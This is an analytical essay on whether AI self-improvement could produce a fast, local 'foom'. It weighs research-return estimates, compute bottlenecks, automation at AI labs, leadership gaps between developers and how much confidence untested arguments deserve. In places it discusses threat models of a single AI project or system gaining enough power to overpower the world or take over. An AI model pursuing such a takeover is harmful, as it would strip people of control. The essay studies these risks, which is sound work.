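Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The infinite series of doublings would take about 19 months in total.

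The estimate of a year and a half depends on uncertain values for λ and the starting pace of progress. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although λ is supposed to reflect duplicated work and so shouldn't exceed 1. Computing power was growing quickly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may give software credit for gains that came from bigger computers. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio would stretch a year and a half to nearly two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months. With λ at 1 and that starting pace, progress would take nearly four years to become ten times as fast.

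Other errors could push r the other way. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and none allows for the possibility that one brilliant AI could do what any number of mediocre ones couldn't. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year. Curves of this kind can fit the past well and still predict the future badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is weeks away, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

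### Better workers or more of them

The basic model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

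Tadepalli estimated capability using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The spread of task lengths in METR's test suite suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but the plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below that threshold.

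Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The computing power that AI needs for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold, which gives the ratio of 1.07 in the table. The 2.5-fold figure pools four estimates that range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Using only the lowest estimate would put the ratio near 0.1, and using only the highest would put it at 1.36. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contributed only 2.6-fold of it. If many improvements pay off only as computing power grows, software progress could slow sharply when hardware stops growing.

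Tadepalli then sampled all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in 7% both did. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

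Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. In the model, AI never takes over research completely or has better research judgment than any person. Including either possibility could make an explosion more likely. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and including that could make an explosion less likely. The model is much better evidence that efficiency is the thing to measure than that an explosion is as likely as not.

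### Computers for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training systems, which takes computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough computers for a few hundred experiments, most of the researchers could not test their ideas. More thinking might make up for fewer experiments, but only to some extent, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, so extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. If it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

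Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and the answer depends on which version is right. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. For example, if an informative experiment always needs 1% as much computing power as the largest run, and that run becomes ten times bigger, a fixed stock of computers can support only a tenth as many experiments. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs in the same proportion.

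Researchers can already learn a good deal from small experiments, however. They have found regular patterns in how performance improves with scale, and a million AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate from small tests to large ones. Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to settle the question, since Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't exist for most of the period that Whitfill and Wu studied. The computing bottleneck is still the best specific reason to doubt a takeoff of weeks, because that scenario depends on an enormous number of researchers sharing roughly the same computers.

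People could also be the bottleneck. If they must still do a tenth of the tasks in AI research, and other tasks can't substitute for those, research effort can't rise more than tenfold however many AIs help. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. So a human bottleneck would still leave room for a large acceleration, and the limit would rise as AI learned to do more of the remaining tasks.

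The loop might also run quickly without making AI better at everything. An AI can test a change to AI software and see the result at once, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Foom requires an AI able to overpower the world, and a takeoff in narrow abilities could satisfy the equation without producing one.

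### What AI has sped up so far

AI already does a good deal of the work at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that handing work to AI is speeding up the company's development of new systems, but adds that AI can't yet design its own successor unaided and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". Chan and colleagues cite later figures from Anthropic, in which the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate these figures, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The company has not published the categories or the individual ratings.

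A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it doesn't mean that progress has sped up nearly as much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The speed-up could be larger if people redesigned their work around AI, or smaller if they spent much of the saved time checking its output.

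The figures from OpenAI also measure use. Li and colleagues cite the company's report that by mid-August its coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending is an input, and it could rise this steeply because the agents have become very useful or because the company has more computers and encourages everyone to use them.

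Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop directly. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the figure has been about 9% since companies launched coding agents. They concluded that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

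This is the most direct evidence that an explosion has not already begun. But if the true figure were 1.7 times their estimate, the loop would already have crossed the threshold, and engineers can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

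Progress has sped up on some measures. Tadepalli cites METR figures showing that the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Companies were also spending far more on computers and hiring many more researchers, so the speedup doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Progress could become very fast even without a self-sustaining loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They expect total effort to grow far faster once AI's share rivals that of people, leading to a century of technological progress within a decade. Much of this growth comes from hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that better chips, larger investments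 and better software together multiply AI's effective computing power about tenfold a year, with software contributing only about threefold. An r below 1 would therefore not keep AI progress slow as long as investment kept growing. But a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, far less than foom requires.

### How late the warning would come

Li and colleagues studied how early someone watching progress could notice the acceleration if λ exceeds β. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random times, and more often as the software gets better. An explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but it could happen on a range of dates. Knowing r exactly wouldn't narrow that range much. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so a forecaster whose estimate of that time could be off by half two years before the explosion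 could still be off by half two months before it.

They also derived how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, they need to see about (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3) improvements, where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in either direction. The table applies this formula to the exponents of Chan and colleagues, for improvements of different sizes.

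| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | How much better the software is by then | Share of the expected time already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 3.6 times | 39% |
| 10% | 29 | 16 times | 66% |
| 100% | 8 | 256 times | 88% |

Acceleration can be detected earliest when progress comes from many small improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that past gains in software efficiency came mostly from such improvements, which fits Hanson's view of innovation better than Yudkowsky's. If a few deep insights drove progress, as Yudkowsky expected, most of the time would be gone before the data showed any acceleration. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. So a lack of visible acceleration today is only weak evidence that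 none is coming.

### Near the threshold

When the best estimate of r is close to 1, a small error can change the answer. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about as wide as Tadepalli's range for efficiency. She would need a central estimate of about 2.1 to be 95% sure that r is above 1, or about 0.36 to be 99% sure that it is below 1. The central estimates in the table run from 0.83 to 1.89, so none supports either conclusion with that much confidence. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, she would have to know r to within about 8% to be 95% sure of an explosion. At present, the highest plausible value is more than five times the lowest.

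These estimates also weaken Yudkowsky's "flatline or FOOM" argument, which left almost no room for a gradual takeoff. Takeoff can be gradual if r is close to 1, even if it isn't exactly 1, because growth then stays close to a steady exponential through many doublings. Several of the published estimates are close to 1.

A high r wouldn't be enough for a fast takeoff either. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings fit within six months only if λ − β is at least 2, about five times the figure that Chan and colleagues use. Otherwise, a takeoff that short requires a sudden jump in the number of AI researchers and enough computing power to keep them productive. Confidence in a takeoff of weeks therefore requires confidence in both that jump and the computing power for experiments, and there is little evidence on either.

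Yudkowsky could fairly reply that these models leave out what he cares about most. They describe more and cheaper researchers of roughly human quality, whereas his strongest prediction is about a mind well above von Neumann's level that redesigns itself. Ord similarly says that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a labour explosion, and that an intelligence explosion might go further. If so, estimates of r near 1 neither refute nor support Yudkowsky's conditional claim, which then rests on the causal argument alone.

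The same uncertainty limits what sceptics can claim. A sceptic might think the loop has a 50% chance of sustaining itself, and that foom can't happen unless it does. She can then put foom below 1% only if she thinks foom's other requirements, including a very short takeoff and one project staying far ahead, have less than a 2% chance of all being met even if the loop sustains itself.

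## Can one project pull far ahead?

Foom requires both extremely fast improvement and one project leaving the others behind. If every developer had a self-sustaining feedback loop, AI could improve extremely fast without any one project getting ahead. After weeks of debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

### Content and architecture

Hanson divided an AI system into content and architecture. Content is the many small parts that people can add, swap or copy one at a time. Architecture is the few design choices that everything else depends on. On a phone, the apps are content and the operating system is architecture.

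Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who have paying customers, mostly follow the same architectural standards, and share content. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating better content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead. But if a few architectural insights matter most, one team might find them and keep them to itself. He suspected that the whole dispute depended on how powerful such insights are and how quickly one team could find them.

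Hanson then imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, which is just enough extra ability to find the next one. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought this "nowhere near enough" for one AI to take over the world. He also saw no sign of such a series. In AI research he had seen endless variations on a few old architectural ideas, in systems that had too little content.

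A factor of a million would be enough if a takeover needs Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude, but far too little if it needs Hanson's twenty. Hanson's request for evidence is harder to answer, because a three-week takeoff would need about one of these insights a day.

Leaks would also greatly reduce the project's lead. If rivals soon learned ten of the twenty insights, the lead would be about a thousandfold instead of a millionfold. If they learned eighteen, it would be fourfold.

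AI architecture has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Most leading language models use versions of one design, the transformer. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay noted that several rival designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the rival designs might share a limitation that a completely different approach would avoid.

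In his printed reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky didn't address the arithmetic. He said it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't zoom ahead of each other than that they wouldn't zoom ahead of people. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Yudkowsky's point is a reason to worry about a takeoff shared by many AIs, but it isn't an argument that one project would win.

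### What makes a winner's lead large

Three weeks earlier, Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best firm in a market gets ahead of the rest, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Leaks reduce the lead because rivals copy the best product. Shared standards reduce it further, since a firm can more easily use what it learns from a rival that builds things in the same way. Lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, increases the lead because a firm that gets them right can be far better than the others, whereas thousands of small choices tend to average out. Cumulative advantage, where winning one round helps a firm win the next, also increases the lead. Having more competitors narrows the gap between first and second place but widens the gap between the winner and the average.

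Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's whole list and added to it, mainly with "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He focused mostly on recursivity, cumulative advantage, and how differently the competitors are designed, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. He also expected competitors racing for a single enormous prize to share less than those expecting steady profits. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

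Neither man said how much weight each factor should get, so we can't answer the question from the list alone. But we can now observe several factors, such as how quickly rivals catch up and whether the leader's margin grows.

### Who has led since 2023

The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on more than 50 tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 more models led, for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days each. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, competition has become much fiercer.

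But many of these changes were from one OpenAI model to the next, so the table counts by company, using Epoch AI's release dates and scores for each model.

| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
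| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | – |

OpenAI led for 86% of the time up to June 2026, and no rival kept it out of first place for more than twelve weeks, so first place is less open than changes in the leading model suggest. The website Globaia, using a more recent version of Epoch's data, counts 12 changes in the leading company instead of nine.

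But OpenAI has not pulled steadily away. It was 7.5 points ahead of its nearest rival when it released o1 in December 2024, 3.1 points ahead with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 5.8 points ahead with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Then Anthropic narrowly passed it in June. If cumulative advantage were strong, these margins should have grown. The largest lead also shrank within five weeks, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model within three points of o1, although DeepSeek had been able to study an early version of o1 since September.

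The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took the lead in June, is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the index and 0.3 points behind it in another. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on a different index.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how quickly abilities spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI found that the best of them lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled results. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The six-month estimate seems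 more accurate, because the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. On the same index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

These are short leads if progress takes years, but a lead of several months would be long in a takeoff of a few weeks.

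### The price of being first

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000. At that price, Grok 4's training would have cost roughly $330 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

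This counts against the basement version of foom, at least if powerful AI comes from today's methods. In 2022 Christiano predicted that the most powerful systems would come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He expected clever ideas to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. A project that already had such a large budget would also gain relatively less from the sudden expansion onto other people's computers that Yudkowsky described.

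But spending more doesn't guarantee a lead. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored about three points higher, although Epoch estimates that GPT-5's training used only about an eighth as much computing power. Epoch labels these estimates speculative. Catching up costs even less. DeepSeek's V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, about eight and a half months later, with perhaps a seventh of GPT-5's computing power. At the same price per operation, V4-Pro's training run would have cost about $6.5 million. High costs therefore keep small teams from reaching the front, but they don't stop well-funded rivals from catching up with the leader.

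### A steady slope with one bend

If single insights produced large gains, the top score should sometimes jump. Since September 2024 it has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year. The rate did increase in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and found that scores rose about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

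The largest single step came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, which had been released 84 days earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about thirteen months, so by AI Impacts' measure this was a jump of about ten months, far below its ten-year cutoff. Since o1, no new leader in Epoch's list has beaten the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about three months of progress.

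Reasoning models were the kind of advance Yudkowsky had in mind, since one idea changed the pace of the whole field. But Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within about six months of the first one. A large advance helps a project pull far ahead only if its competitors can't copy it.

A steady score doesn't guarantee steady growth in what AI can do, because a point on the index is not a unit of power and the tests can't detect abilities they don't measure.

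### Models the public hasn't seen

The index covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. One of Epoch's tables lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased, with no score. A company can also give a new model to a few chosen partners before releasing it to the public.

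Withholding models hides a lead only if some companies do it for longer than others. If the leader keeps each new model private for six months and its rival for one, the leader's true lead is five months longer than it looks. If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, so the real lead could be nine or ten months even if the public one is four or five.

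Secrecy could matter more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic has measured a rapid rise in the work its own AI completes, and it is the first to have any new methods this work produces. Human researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but AI systems stay with the company that runs them. Information leaks, the factor Hanson relied on most, could therefore decline just as progress speeds up.

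Christiano expects AI's improvements to AI to resemble ordinary research, which companies can learn from each other. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's picture, in which an AI's improvements to itself look so unlike ordinary research that rivals can't use them. AI systems that now write code use much the same tools and styles as human programmers, which favours Christiano's view, but this could change if AI far surpassed human researchers.

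### Small gaps before a threshold

A defender of foom can say that we should expect small gaps like today's before the critical point. Suppose two developers each have a feedback loop whose k (the average number of further improvements each improvement directly produces) rises by 0.001 a month, and one developer is a month behind. When the leader's k is 0.9, each improvement starts a chain averaging 10 improvements, compared with 9.9 for its rival. At 0.99, the averages are 100 and 91. At 0.999, they are 1,000 and 500, and a month later the leader reaches the critical point, where its chains have no limit. The leader's advantage was only 1% a little over eight years before that point, and 10% ten months before it.

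The rival reaches the same point a month later, however, so the leader has to get far enough ahead within that month or find a way to stop the rival. How far ahead it gets depends on how quickly its software improves. The table shows the leader's advantage if the rival follows the same path after a fixed delay.

| Time for software quality to double | Rival one month behind | Rival four months behind |
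|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 week | 20 times | 170,000 times |

A faster takeoff is therefore more likely to be local. If takeoff takes only weeks, a lead of a few months could be enough for one project to win, and that project could be an ordinary large company. Someone who is confident that takeoff will be that fast should also think it fairly likely to be local. In a takeoff lasting several years, a rival four months behind would probably still be able to compete.

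This is a good reply to anyone who thinks close competition rules out foom, but it depends on doublings taking about a week, and the evidence for that is weak. The table's results also depend on the rival learning nothing from the leader, and on both having enough computing power for experiments. Today's gaps are compatible with foom, but we would see the same gaps if no threshold existed.

### Updating on investment

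In a reply to Byrnes, who still expects something close to the 2008 picture, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely, "maybe 3%", that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would take an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group built powerful AI. He excluded cases where other groups were deliberately holding back, for example because of regulation. He thought events had counted against the basement picture but had not refuted it.

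He reasoned that the basement picture makes almost no prediction about how much companies would invest before powerful AI arrives, while a slower, more continuous takeoff predicts massive investment. Since that investment happened, he thought it favoured the slower takeoff by something like 2 to 1. He added that this wouldn't make much difference to someone who was very confident.

The arithmetic supports him. Someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff by a small team, and otherwise expected a slower one, had odds of 9 to 1. Halving them gives 9 to 2, or about 82%. Someone who started at 30% had odds of 3 to 7, which become 3 to 14, or about 18%. They began 60 percentage points apart and are now 64 apart, although both accepted the same evidence and became less confident. Moving the first person from 90% to even odds would take evidence nine times as likely under a slower takeoff as under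 a sudden one.

The factor should be larger for Yudkowsky's version, since he expected AI to have little economic effect before takeoff. If the investment was four times as likely under a slower takeoff as under his, 90% confidence in his version falls to 69%, and 30% falls to 10%. The factor might be smaller for Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a different design that could run on a single gaming chip. But companies could also use the computers they bought for language models to test other designs, so a small team would still have to find the right one before much richer rivals did.

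Greenblatt thought a sudden advance was more likely when he didn't require that a tiny team make it. He gave about a 10% chance to a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can do all AI research by itself, and about 20% to one at any time before wildly superhuman AI. On Epoch's index, two years of progress is about 28 points, more than four times the largest step since 2023.

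## How much confidence can an untested argument carry?

Someone can find every step of the argument for foom convincing and still wonder how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has, say, a one in a billion chance of happening, that figure is the probability if the expert's argument is sound. To estimate the actual probability, a reader also has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

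### Mixing in the chance of error

If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the rule is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

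They wrote about very low estimates, but noted that the same doubt also lowers very high ones. Suppose the argument for foom has a 70% chance of being sound, and foom is 95% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it isn't. The overall probability of foom is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 70%. Only three of those percentage points come from the case where the argument fails. Unless there is another good reason to expect foom, a forecaster can't be much surer of it than she is of the argument.

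To reach 95% overall, she would need to be more confident in nearly every estimate. If foom were 99% likely when the argument is sound and 10% likely otherwise, the argument would need about a 95.5% chance of being sound, since (0.95 − 0.10)/(0.99 − 0.10) ≈ 0.955.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into the soundness of its theory, its model and its calculation. To forecast whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the asteroid's position and speed, and then does the calculation. In Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips, the theory is that progress depends on how much thinking researchers do, and the model is that an AI rewriting itself would behave like those engineers. Anyone can check the calculation, so the doubt is about the theory and the model. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate,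 and the model has a 78% chance given the theory, the argument has about a 70% chance of being sound. Raising that to 95.5% would take about 98% for each.

Even arguments that colleagues can check contain many errors. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying mistakes. Nobody has a comparable error rate for arguments about unprecedented technology, but the false alarms found in the retrospective test suggest that it is much higher. For now, 95% confidence that such an argument is sound seems unjustified.

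A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments are each 70% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 9%, and the credence rises to about 87%. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, the credence is 82%. Yudkowsky's three slogans probably overlap at least that much, because all of them would weaken if gains in intelligence became much harder to find just above human level.

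### Doubt about the doubters

The same rule applies to anyone who dismisses foom. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from physics, in which the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper points out that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate.

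Arguments against foom are less secure than particle physics. The table shows how sure each side must be of its own argument, assuming that a sound argument for foom makes it 99% likely and a sound argument against it makes it 0.1% likely. The fallback is the probability of foom if the argument fails.

| Fallback | Soundness needed to put foom at 95% | Soundness needed to put foom below 1% |
|---|---|---|
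| 2% | 95.9% | 53% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 91% |
| 50% | 91.8% | 98% |

The fallback matters much more to the sceptic than to the believer, who needs an argument that is more than 90% likely to be sound whatever the fallback is. A sceptic who starts out thinking that a lone, sudden, superpowerful AI is unlikely can reach Hanson's 1% with a fairly weak argument, but a sceptic who starts from ignorance would need a nearly perfect argument.

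So the two sides will disagree about the fallback, and there is no neutral way to set it. Estimates from the lists of past cases ranged from 3% to 50%. The 10% used here is also a judgment, though it is close to the probability that Christiano, a critic of the argument, gives to the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky describes.

A believer can also say that not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Tallinn, and it is correct. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a threshold exists, and that it is equally likely to lie at any of four levels of AI ability. Not knowing which level it is doesn't lower the 80%. If AI passes two of the levels without a takeoff, her credence in a threshold should fall to 67%, but her credence that it lies at the next level should rise from 20% to 33%.

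But the 80% needs a justification, and ignorance can't provide one. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and he doesn't think anyone else knows it either. He thinks it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He applies the mixing rule informally when he forecasts the arrival of AI that can do 90% of knowledge work, setting aside some probability for being fundamentally wrong about everything and some for the possibility that the smart people who expect AI to be a normal technology are right.

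### Should they meet in the middle?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had heard each other's arguments, and their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more. If two equally good thermometers show different temperatures, the owner of one has no reason to trust hers more. Some philosophers think we should treat disagreement between equally informed people the same way.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same assumptions and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

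Yudkowsky explained how this works in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", a post from the last days of the 2008 debate. One reasoner says that a fair coin has landed heads with 80% probability, so she must have evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1. A second reasoner hears this and puts the probability of heads at 25%. He has already counted her evidence, so his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and she should accept his answer.

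Now suppose he thinks she overrates her evidence, and counts it as only 2 to 1 for heads. Since he is at 25%, his own evidence must favour tails by 6 to 1. If she is convinced that hers is worth 4 to 1, she should settle on 40%. (The printed post has 57%, which doesn't follow from its other numbers.) Partial distrust lets them go on disagreeing, but she has still moved from 80% to 40%.

Yudkowsky listed three grounds for maintaining a disagreement: the other person has clearly made flawed arguments, clearly hasn't taken yours into account, or is clearly overconfident. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists, and advised that if the fault isn't obvious to onlookers, "maybe you shouldn't be confident of resolving the disagreement there". Onlookers have been divided over foom for eighteen years, so none of the three grounds is clear by this test. Hanson added that if he knew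 Yudkowsky disagreed with people only when one of these grounds clearly held, he would take Yudkowsky's persistence as a sign that one did, and back down. So anyone who relies on these grounds must also assume that the other person doesn't believe they are being applied honestly.

Yudkowsky made a fuller case against deference in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He opposed what he called modest epistemology, roughly the rule that people should replace their own judgment with the average view of experts or peers. He thought we should first ask why we would expect a group to be right. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money from it. The governors of the Bank of Japan had no such incentive, and Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the bank was keeping monetary policy too tight. The bank changed course in 2013, and he took Japan's better growth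 afterwards as confirmation.

This is a good reason not to defer to AI researchers as a group, since hardly anyone gets paid for being right about takeoff. But it gives little reason to favor Yudkowsky over Hanson or Christiano, who have no worse incentives than he does and have spent years on the same arguments. The Japanese case was also easier, because Yudkowsky was choosing between established schools of economists and events tested his choice within a few years.

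### What researchers say when asked

Hanson wrote in "What Core Argument?" that the growth Yudkowsky expected was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists or other specialists would estimate. Most surveys of AI researchers are about when human-level AI will arrive, so they can't settle whether he was right about specialists' views, but a few have included questions about what would happen after that.

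In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 299 researchers rated how likely a version of the feedback argument was to be broadly correct. According to this version, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
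|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 40% or less | 47% |

The middle respondent was only just inside the 41–60% band. Foom is a much stronger claim, since it has to happen within months instead of five years, with one project far ahead. Anyone who accepts foom should accept the milder argument too, so at most 9% of these researchers could consistently put foom above 80%, even assuming that AI does nearly all the research. Hanson was right that few specialists would share high confidence in foom. But the loop itself is hardly a fringe idea, since 29% rated it above 60%.

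The researchers may not have thought about the question for long. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked an earlier group how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The chance of a transition within weeks would be lower than that 10%.

Small changes in wording can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both dates and notes that only 10% of the invited researchers responded. AI Impacts published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.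 Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That check can't detect whether people who worry about AI are more likely to respond.

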